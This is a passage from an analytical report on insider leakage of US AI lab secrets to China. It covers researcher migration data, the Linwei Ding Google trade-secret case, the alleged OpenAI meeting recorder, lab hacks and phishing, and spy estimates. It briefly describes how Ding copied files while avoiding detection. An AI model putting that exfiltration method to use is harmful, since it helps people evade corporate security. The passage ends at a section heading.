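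The 70.3% figure, whatever its base, covers only people who had worked on a paper by a Chinese company, so most of them would be expected to be in China. It doesn't measure the chance that a Chinese researcher who goes abroad will come back. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers go to America, 900 stay, and all 100 who return join one firm in Hangzhou. A study of that firm would find that all its US-trained employees had come home, although 90% of those who went to America had stayed. The Hoover and Carnegie findings are therefore compatible. The Hoover study describes American universities as training researchers who leave, but its data omit Chinese researchers who trained in America and never worked for DeepSeek.

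The data on individual careers also look unreliable. The US institutions listed for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, FuelCell Energy, Boston Children's Hospital and a medical centre in Illinois. One of the nine authors with long US stays has an eight-year record at the University of California, Los Angeles and Optica, a society for optics researchers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is listed as having moved back and forth between the US and China, although press profiles describe a career spent in China. OpenAlex assembles its author profiles automatically and has most likely merged some DeepSeek staff with other scientists of the same name. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in Roman letters, as the two Yao Shunyus do.

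Merging a person with a namesake abroad adds foreign affiliations they never had, so the true share of authors with wholly Chinese careers is probably higher than the study's 53.5%. The same error inflates the number with US ties and makes their average citation count, 4,108, hard to trust. The claim that people with longer US stays were no more likely to remain there is based on only 13 people, some of whom may be misidentified.

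A bias in the other direction inflates the wholly Chinese share. DeepSeek credits non-research staff as authors, and they are less likely than its researchers to have studied abroad. Of the 197 people listed on its V3 model, 47 labelled data or worked on business and compliance. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten had a wholly Chinese career in the 2026 data.

DeepSeek evidently built strong models with a team mostly trained in China, and it did not need returnees from American labs to do so. Leaks from those labs are still possible, because a company can learn a rival's methods without hiring anyone who has worked abroad.

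### Why people leave and why they stay

Researchers who leave usually mention both problems in the United States and better prospects in China. Sheehan and Zhuang trace much of the pressure to 2018, when Washington began to tighten student visas and discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Students waited a long time for visa renewals and didn't know whether they could finish their degrees. The pandemic then closed the border, and in late 2025 the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30% of what it had been before the pandemic.

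Researchers of Chinese descent also faced suspicion from the US government. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that led to widespread investigations of academics of Chinese descent. The department ended it in 2022. Several prominent cases collapsed, but those cases still frightened many people who were never investigated. Some engineers and researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that US customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices or those of friends and colleagues. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Another survey, of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent working in the US, found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving.

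Neither survey was specifically about AI, and people who feel threatened may be more likely to respond. Thinking about leaving is also very different from leaving, as the 87 out of 100 show. The surveys are better evidence of the climate people worked in than of how many would leave.

It is harder to say how many people the China Initiative drove out. The Korean article cites Stanford figures showing that 900 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the US left in 2010, and 2,621 left in 2021. About two-thirds of the 2021 group went to mainland China or Hong Kong. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) counts returns to China from all countries and in all fields, and finds 31 in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Both series started rising long before 2018, when China was already spending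 more on science. The pandemic also overlapped with most of the Initiative. Times Higher Education reports that departures accelerated in 2018, so the programme probably added to a trend already under way.

China has become more attractive to researchers as its companies have caught up. Matt Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago people had to come to the United States to do the best AI research, but that in 2025 there were plenty of chances to do it in China. Returnees also often get more control than they had in America. ByteDance had Wu report directly to its chief executive, and Tencent put Yao in charge of both its language models and the computing systems that train them. Yao said he wanted to build a long-term organisation in China to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher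 Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. Zhu Song-Chun, who went back in 2020 after 28 years in the United States and founded an AI institute in Beijing, reportedly told a friend that China had given him resources he could never have had in America. He has also spoken in television interviews of his duty to the country.

Location matters more in robotics than in most of AI. Shenzhen has more than 100 companies making humanoid robots, and a researcher there can get a motor or sensor quickly and have a broken machine repaired nearby. Jiang Xu said he chose robotics because of China's supply chain and hardware.

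Sources disagree on how pay compares. Lee still sees a wide gap in Silicon Valley's favour, while Damien Ma says that Chinese pay has come fairly close to American levels. Headhunters told the Financial Times that some Chinese offers are worth more than American ones after tax and living costs. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao, in an interview carried by The Business Times, that leading Chinese technology companies were offering 2 to 3 million yuan a year (very roughly $300,000 to $400,000) for technical management jobs. Meta reportedly offered OpenAI's staff far more, but few people anywhere receive such offers.

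Researchers also have reasons to stay in the US. Lee warns that Chinese academia has many bureaucratic and political constraints, and that some returnees lose their foreign collaborators. Lu Zhang, the investor who founded Fusion Fund, thinks Silicon Valley is still the best place to raise money quickly, work with experienced colleagues and test new ideas fast. Family, housing and children's schooling can be reasons to stay or to return. China also limits some AI specialists' travel abroad, so a returnee may find it harder to leave again.

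### What a lawful return transfers

A researcher who takes a job in China may use their general skill and experience there, because US trade secret law protects only particular information that an employer keeps confidential. They may not take documents, code or unpublished methods that belong to the old employer, and a confidentiality agreement still binds them after they leave. In California, where most of the frontier labs have their headquarters, nearly all contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor are unenforceable.

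The value of what a researcher takes with them depends on where they worked and how recently. Yang had mainly been a doctoral student, and his best-known work was already published. He brought Moonshot experience in choosing problems and running experiments, along with contacts among leading researchers. Wu knew how Google organises hundreds of people around one model. Tian had worked on OpenAI's multimodal models until shortly before he joined Tencent, so he probably knows more that is recent and unpublished, though some of it will soon be out of date. There is no public evidence that any of them broke an obligation to a former employer.

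The new employer's gain is very hard to measure. Dai Mingjie, who studies public policy at South China University of Technology, says the movement of people between countries has shortened the Chinese technology industry's learning curve. Tencent says work on its Hunyuan models became noticeably more active after Yao arrived. But Tencent also gave him more authority and control over its computing systems, so knowledge he brought from OpenAI cannot account for all of the improvement.

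The stay rate doesn't measure leakage. Five of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees became professors, and taking published research from an American university to a Chinese one leaks nothing. The 100 researchers were conference authors, many of them at universities with few commercial secrets. Sheehan and Zhuang don't report how many of the 41 in companies work at frontier labs, or what any of them have access to.

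People who stay can also leak technology. An employee can pass on files for years without changing jobs, and a foreign intelligence service would usually want a source to stay where the secrets are. If the group included such a person, they would most likely be among the 87 who stayed. Serious leaks would therefore be possible even at a stay rate of 100%, and a much lower rate would not mean that any had occurred.

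## Court cases and reported incidents

Court cases are the most direct evidence that secrets leave American AI companies through staff, because the accuser has to show who took what and the accused can respond. The trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, produced the fullest record. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing Google's designs for AI supercomputers while he was setting up a company in China. It also convicted him of economic espionage, but the judge threw out that part of the verdict in August. The other prominent cases involve a Saudi engineer, an unidentified hacker and staff who moved between American companies. No court has found in any of them that someone took a frontier model's weights.

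### Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. He wrote software that helps graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, work efficiently in Google's data centres. Google limited its most sensitive documents to employees who needed them for their work, and Ding was one of those employees. When he started copying files in May 2022, he was not a foreign person under US export law because he was a permanent resident. The OpenAI engineer arrested in 2026 was not a foreign person either.

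According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding pasted text from internal documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google logged file transfers from its network, but prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads continued until May 2023.

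Reports of how much he took vary, partly because prosecutors raised the figure as the case went on. They first alleged more than 500 files, and by 2025 more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives a final total of 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, mentions only "more than two thousand pages". That figure probably covers the documents that prosecutors charged as trade secrets, while the 14,000 pages include everything he uploaded.

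The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card that moves data between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights. Without an advanced factory to make the chips, a Chinese company would probably have gained less from the chip designs than from the methods for running large groups of chips, which it could try to adapt to whatever chips it could buy.

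Ding had business reasons for taking this material. In June 2022, less than a month after his first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer, for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software to manage large groups of AI chips. In a document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group, the company claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

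Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The Justice Department's account of the trial traces the files from Google's network to Ding's cloud account and then to his own computer, but does not describe anyone else receiving them. A theft conviction does not require that anyone else received the files, so the verdict is compatible with Fondo's claim.

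#### How Google found out

Google noticed nothing until 2 December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and he resigned on 26 December.

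Three days after that, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Its staff searched his network history only after learning this, and found the year of uploads. Camera footage also showed a colleague, an intern according to Mint, scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

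Google had security guards, transfer logs, limits on network access from China, and automatic alerts for an employee who seemed to be in two places at once, but it still took 19 months to find the first upload. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour, "but not quite as blatantly", since Ding had advertised Google's technology to investors. If he had avoided publicity, Google might have known only about the December upload.

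#### Why the judge rejected the espionage verdict

The Economic Espionage Act contains two main offences. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. For economic espionage, they must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one, such as a government-controlled company. Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of each offence, one pair for each category of document.

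Prosecutors' evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state was mostly about his plans for Zhisuan. He cited national AI policies in his presentations. He also applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Prosecutors also said he meant to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and develop chips.

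Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that much of this evidence showed an interest in state customers, but it dated from the last months of 2023, and Ding had finished the uploads that spring. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned from the start to work with the state, and that downloading the same files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of one continuing crime. Chhabria answered that the theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had never put the December theory to the jury.

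In August, a US judge acquitted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that nothing at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government, and that the evidence from late 2023 suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge upheld the seven theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Justice Department's January announcement predates this ruling, so it is out of date on the economic espionage convictions.

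#### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Prosecutors had asked for 70 months. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, and the probation office had recommended six months at most, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*.

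Chhabria sentenced Ding above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it understated the seriousness of the crime, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, so the low range suggests that the court did not find a large loss. At the sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", but twelve days earlier he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The first description may refer to the copying and the second to Ding's attempts to profit from it.

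Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department can appeal because a win would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

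In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and on three firms linked to it, under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. The department acted on its own finding, without needing a jury verdict. It said MiraclePlus had provided seed money for a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The indictment alleges that Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital, but it is unclear whether any money changed hands. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

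### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. On 30 September, employees had found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It had been there for about two days, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

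Unlike Ding, whose job entitled him to read the documents he copied, Alfozan had no authority to use the conference room. The room had no camera when the device was installed. Footage from nearby showed him close to the room almost a dozen times in September, according to the Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

OpenAI said it used its own models to work out what the device was and who had planted it. It also installed a camera. On 5 October the camera recorded Alfozan entering the room and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere in the building and found a similar recorder. Investigators say someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife had asked how to build such a device, disguise it and control it remotely.

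Prosecutors say they recovered 540 recordings from one of an OpenAI employee's devices, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026), they allege that he uploaded some to Dropbox, transcribed them with AI, and sorted the files by date and subject. They also found photographs of a partnership document marked "confidential" on his phone.

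OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. In November a prosecutor told the court that he had trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, since people can reveal an unpublished method in a meeting without showing any code.

Nobody has established who the recordings were for, and the criminal complaint does not state their purpose. In *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, Metz and Mekelburg report that prosecutors opposing bail described frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI project. Alfozan and his family held one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His lawyers said that his wife had to leave by that date because her work authorisation had ended, and that the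 electronic devices in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box.

The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay the engineer's entire bond, which worried the magistrate judge, Alex Tse. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Tse asked whether the consulate would still pay if the bond were $10 million, and compared the offer to a blank cheque. Tse refused bail on 19 October.

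A month later prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. On 24 November Tse granted bail of $1 million, with a curfew and an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, a remark also reported in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence wants a delay.

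In both prosecutions, officials' public statements went further than the government could show in court. After Ding's conviction, an FBI official said he had stolen secrets "on behalf of China's government", a claim Chhabria later found unproved. After Alfozan's arrest, the attorney general said "a Saudi national" had tried to steal sensitive communications and described a serious threat to national security. The prosecutors' later statement in court is the better guide to what the government knows about a foreign state's role.

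### Attacks from outside

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they believed the person was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

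The breach could still have exposed algorithmic secrets, because employees discussed their work on the forum in ordinary language. There is no public evidence that an employee helped the hacker.

In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported that hackers had tried to trick fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation. The hackers sent emails about problems with an AI tool, asked for help from technical staff, and attached a file that would install software for controlling the reader's computer. Proofpoint could not firmly attribute the campaign to a government, though other security researchers had linked earlier uses of the software to Chinese-speaking operators.

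That October, OpenAI said the same group, which it suspected was based in China, had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent such emails to OpenAI employees. It said the attempt had failed. An employee of any nationality can unintentionally give attackers access by opening the attachment, so training and email filters are more useful against this kind of attack than background checks.

### Secrets that went to American rivals

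Staff also take secrets from one American company to another. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car programme, took confidential files before leaving and later became an executive at Uber. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, sued Uber in 2017, saying it had become suspicious after a supplier mistakenly copied it into an email containing drawings of an Uber circuit board. Uber settled the next year by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million.

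Prosecutors then charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft or attempted theft. He pleaded guilty to one, and in August 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. His prison sentence was about six months longer than Ding's, although his case involved no foreign country.

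In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok chatbot before accepting a job at OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI staff to get xAI's source code and business secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the suit part of a campaign of harassment by Musk. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that the complaint described the behaviour of former xAI employees but did not show that OpenAI had told them to steal anything or had used anything they took.

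Some suits involve commercial information instead of technology. Scale AI, which prepares training data, sued its competitor Mercor and a former Scale employee in September 2025, alleging that he had taken more than 100 documents about customers. A complaint presents one side's allegations, and a company may sue for reasons largely unrelated to lost secrets, such as discouraging other staff from leaving. These suits are good evidence that companies worry about what departing employees take, but weaker evidence that a particular theft occurred.

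### Why the cases cannot give a rate

| Case | Access | What left the company | For whom | How it came to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Authorised through his job | Documents on AI chips and supercomputers | His start-up in China; help for the Chinese state unproved | Google noticed a later upload, then learned of his pitch to investors | Theft convictions stand; both sides are appealing |
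| Alfozan, OpenAI | Employee, but with no authority to use the room | Alleged recordings of meetings | Unknown | Staff found the recorder | Not-guilty plea; trial due in January 2027 |
| OpenAI breach, 2023 | None; an outside hacker | Details from staff discussions | Unknown; executives suspected a private individual | The New York Times reported it in 2024 | No publicly known charge |
| Proofpoint campaign, 2024 | None; emails to staff | Nothing publicly known | Unknown; possible link with China | Proofpoint detected the emails | No publicly known charge |
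| Levandowski, Google | Authorised through his job | Files on self-driving cars | Himself and, Waymo alleged, Uber | Waymo's investigation and a misdirected email | Guilty plea, prison sentence, then a pardon |
| xAI against OpenAI | Former xAI staff | Alleged source code and business secrets | Allegedly OpenAI | xAI's complaint | Judge dismissed the first version in February 2026 |

This table includes only incidents that someone noticed and made public. A company may prefer to keep an incident quiet because disclosure can alarm customers and investors and raise questions about its security. OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed out of public view for more than a year and came to light only because someone spoke to a newspaper. Other incidents are presumably missing from the table.

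The cases also over-represent copied files, because copying leaves records. If Ding had only told an acquaintance how Google schedules work across its chips, Google would have had no upload to find, and prosecutors would have had to prove what he said. The OpenAI case is unusual because the alleged method turned talk into files, which investigators could recover and count.

The defendants' nationalities also do not show which employees are most likely to leak, because prosecutors put special effort into thefts with a foreign connection. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced Ding's arrest in 2024, an assistant attorney general credited the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a unit set up to keep countries such as China from acquiring advanced technology. Foreign nationals therefore probably make up a larger share of defendants in criminal cases than of everyone who steals secrets.

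Civil suits are likely to underrepresent leaks to Chinese companies. xAI can sue OpenAI in California, demand its documents and collect damages if it wins. An American company is much less likely to get documents or damages from a competitor in Shanghai, so it may not sue when an employee leaves to work there.

The share of thefts that anyone detects is unknown. If half of thefts like Ding's reach a court, his conviction suggests there were about two, and if one in a hundred does, it suggests about a hundred. Neither the trial record nor the other cases help to choose between these estimates. The lack of a public case against a Chinese intelligence agent at a frontier lab therefore neither rules out such agents nor supports claims that they are already there.

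Counts of accusations can be too high because they include people who did nothing wrong. A count of China Initiative cases as prosecutors announced them would have included defendants whose cases later collapsed, and a count of verdicts in January 2026 would have listed Ding as an economic spy.

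## Estimates of how many insiders work for a foreign state

Nobody has published a count of foreign agents at the US frontier labs. The public estimates are guesses by former employees, former officials and security consultants, some better informed than others. Prosecution statistics are the closest thing to data, but they cover every industry and include only people investigators caught. The guesses could still be right. In a company with thousands of staff, at least one agent is likely even if only one employee in several thousand works for a foreign state. But a rate that low gives almost no reason to suspect any particular employee.

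Estimates depend heavily on who counts as an agent. A strict definition covers insiders who knowingly pass secrets to a foreign state. It excludes those who steal for their own benefit, as Ding did according to the verdict as it now stands, and those whom an intelligence service uses without their knowledge. People who offer estimates rarely say which of these groups they include.

### Coxon's "90%"

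The best-known estimate is from Jacob Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the main training run of a model. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that can improve itself. In October he told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies at both companies. When Bet-David asked how sure he was, Coxon said "90%", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

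Coxon offered no evidence, the Taiwanese news site UDN notes in *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*. He said that staff talk about spies among themselves, sometimes as a joke, but he called the matter serious, the Argentine news site Infobae reports. This shows that some people inside the labs believe there are spies. But Coxon's job was to train models, not to investigate colleagues, and he left Anthropic after only four months.

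The claim also supported Coxon's argument that the US labs should slow down. The usual objection is that China would then catch up. He replied that an American lead is worth little if China can steal the latest advances at any time, and that a slower America would also mean a slower China. This gave him a reason to find the claim convincing, though that does not make it false. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a month earlier he had said the labs sometimes showed "excessive paranoia of China", which helped them justify pushing ahead. He may hold both views, since spies could exist and companies could still use the fear of them as an excuse for speed.

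Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, wrote on social media that the claim seemed really irresponsible. Coxon had tried to limit the harm by refusing to name anyone, rejecting stereotypes about Chinese people and saying he did not want a witch hunt. When Bet-David brought up an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not consider the man a spy. But listeners who believe there are unnamed Chinese spies at two companies may suspect any Chinese employee there, and those employees cannot clear themselves because the accusation contains no details.

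Coxon proposed vetting all staff more closely. He said the labs do not run background checks for "what could be a superweapon technology" and pointed to the restrictions on companies such as SpaceX, though he admitted he was no expert on security procedures. He expected the government to eventually ban Chinese citizens from the labs, which he found a little sad because they were his friends.

Others in the industry had made similar claims before Coxon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company had fired him for raising concerns about foreign espionage with its board, which OpenAI denied. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he assumed foreign agencies were targeting AI companies and had already obtained some sensitive information, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese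 spying on AI companies*. Amodei has better access to security reports than Coxon had, but he did not describe a case, and he was asking the government for help with security and for tight limits on chip exports to China.

*Spy mania*, an early 2025 post in the newsletter jasmi.news by a journalist who had reported on the subject for Business Insider, says there are probably Chinese spies in Silicon Valley, along with Russian and other ones, but objects to using nationality as the test. It says that some teams at the labs have no members with a US passport, that suspicion and visa trouble already lead talented Chinese researchers to turn down American jobs, and that people the US pushes out will help foreign companies without having to steal anything. A dance partner in a bar had called one woman interviewed for the post a "honeypot", a spy who uses romance to get secrets.

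### Warnings from officials

Current and former officials have given the same warning, mostly in general terms. On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on how threats to the United States had changed since the September 2001 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, would now be looking at frontier model companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the long campaign against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said many US states were poorly equipped to deal with Chinese spying.

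These witnesses gave good reasons to expect attempts, namely that the labs hold valuable secrets and the government has been slow to help protect them. Defense One reports no estimate from them of how many attempts succeed or how many agents are in place. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said in his opening statement that the United States must not copy the surveillance systems of authoritarian governments (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026). At a House China committee hearing in June, some witnesses warned of economic espionage aimed at AI, and others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, 2026).

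Officials spoke more urgently after Alfozan's arrest at OpenAI in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said companies and the government needed to be wary of commercial and state espionage, and that the incident showed how far people would go to keep up with the United States (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. But the arrest was a poor example of state espionage, given what prosecutors conceded in court a month later.

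Some Trump administration officials call the employment of Chinese nationals a national security vulnerability and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The officials may be relying on classified evidence, which outsiders cannot assess.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models since at least late 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Distillation needs no insider. The agencies described the methods and how to detect them, but they have published nothing comparable about agents among lab staff. They may have found few such agents,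 or they may be withholding details to protect their sources.

Several official figures exist, but none counts insiders at the AI labs. The FBI has reported 62 removals of "foreign intelligence threats" in 2026 through its China programme, according to Azernews' *CIA officer warns US technology executives of Chinese intelligence threats*. That figure covers the whole country and every kind of target. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in 2020 that the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence investigation about every ten hours, or close to 900 a year. Investigations begin with suspicion, and many end without a charge.

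The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) cites a European intelligence agency's estimate that China employs about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel. Many of them presumably work in China, since the total includes the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the country's police. The article also reports that Britain's MI5 believes Chinese intelligence may have exploited more than 100 researchers in Britain. Those researchers did not know their findings were going to an intelligence service, so a strict count of agents would exclude them.

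The only figure for how many agents might be undetected comes from Randy Watt, a security consultant whose firm sells threat assessments. "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," he told the Journal after Alfozan's arrest. He cited no data, and Alfozan may not be an agent. Michele Rigby Assad, a former CIA officer who trains companies in counterintelligence, said there were far more Chinese operations in the United States than the FBI had staff to investigate, but she did not say how many involved AI companies. Both may be right, but they sell protection against the threat they describe.

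Professional pressure may also influence what experts say in public. In Michael Cerny and Rory Truex's survey of American foreign policy professionals, about a quarter reported pressure to sound more hawkish on China, and many feared that their ties to the country would make them seem naive or compromised. An expert who doubted the spy claims might therefore keep quiet.

### Prosecutions by ancestry and birthplace

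Studies of criminal cases avoid some of these problems because they count people whom prosecutors named and charged. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim studied 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. He inferred ancestry from names. People with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants up to 2009 and 52% afterwards.

The 52% describes the people charged, not Chinese people in general. Kim's sample has fewer than 200 defendants over 18 years, while more than five million people of Chinese descent live in the United States. Their share of the US population is also the wrong baseline for the 52%, because the people who can steal trade secrets are mostly engineers and scientists, and people of Chinese descent hold a much larger share of those jobs. Kim's method also cannot distinguish Chinese nationals from US citizens of Chinese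 descent.

Kim also found that about 21% of defendants with Chinese names were never proven guilty of spying or any other serious crime, compared with 11% of those with Western names. These defendants were acquitted, had their charges dropped, or pleaded guilty only to minor offences such as making a false statement. Convicted defendants of Asian descent received average sentences of 25 months, compared with 11 months for those with Western names. Kim's explanation is that officials pursued weaker cases when the suspect was Chinese. The evidence fits that, but the gap between 21% and 11% amounts to fewer than ten people in this sample. The longer sentences could partly reflect more serious thefts, or the heavier penalties for helping a foreign government.

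*The US Crackdown on Chinese Economic Espionage Is a Mess* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) identified 77 China Initiative cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and a growing number were against academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese posts or funding on official forms.

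By the end of 2021, only about a quarter of the people and institutions charged under the China Initiative had been convicted. The rest were not necessarily innocent, because some cases were still open and some defendants were Chinese military hackers whom American courts will probably never try. But courts and prosecutors had dismissed several cases against academics, and in January 2022 prosecutors dropped charges against an MIT professor. The Initiative is therefore weak evidence of how many Chinese-origin researchers spy, even though it was the government's largest effort to find them.

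In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Alex Nowrasteh (2021) of the libertarian Cato Institute, which favours more immigration, identified 1,485 people who had committed espionage or related crimes on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States. People born in China, Mexico, Iran, Taiwan and Russia made up 34.7% of the total. The yearly chance of being an identified spy was about six times as high for foreign-born residents (1 in 2.2 million) as for people born in the US (1 in 13.1 million).

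The sixfold difference probably arises both because foreign governments find it easier to recruit their own citizens and because investigators look harder at people with foreign ties. Nowrasteh's data cannot show how much each contributes. Companies were the victims in only about 16% of the cases, so most of the spies in his data had targeted the government.

His rates are also far too low to use for a frontier lab. A company with 5,000 staff would have a 1 in 440 chance of an identified spy in any given year if the foreign-born rate applied to every employee. But that rate is an average over everyone born abroad, including children and farm workers. Intelligence services concentrate on places with secrets, and some of their agents are never identified.

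### The chance of at least one agent

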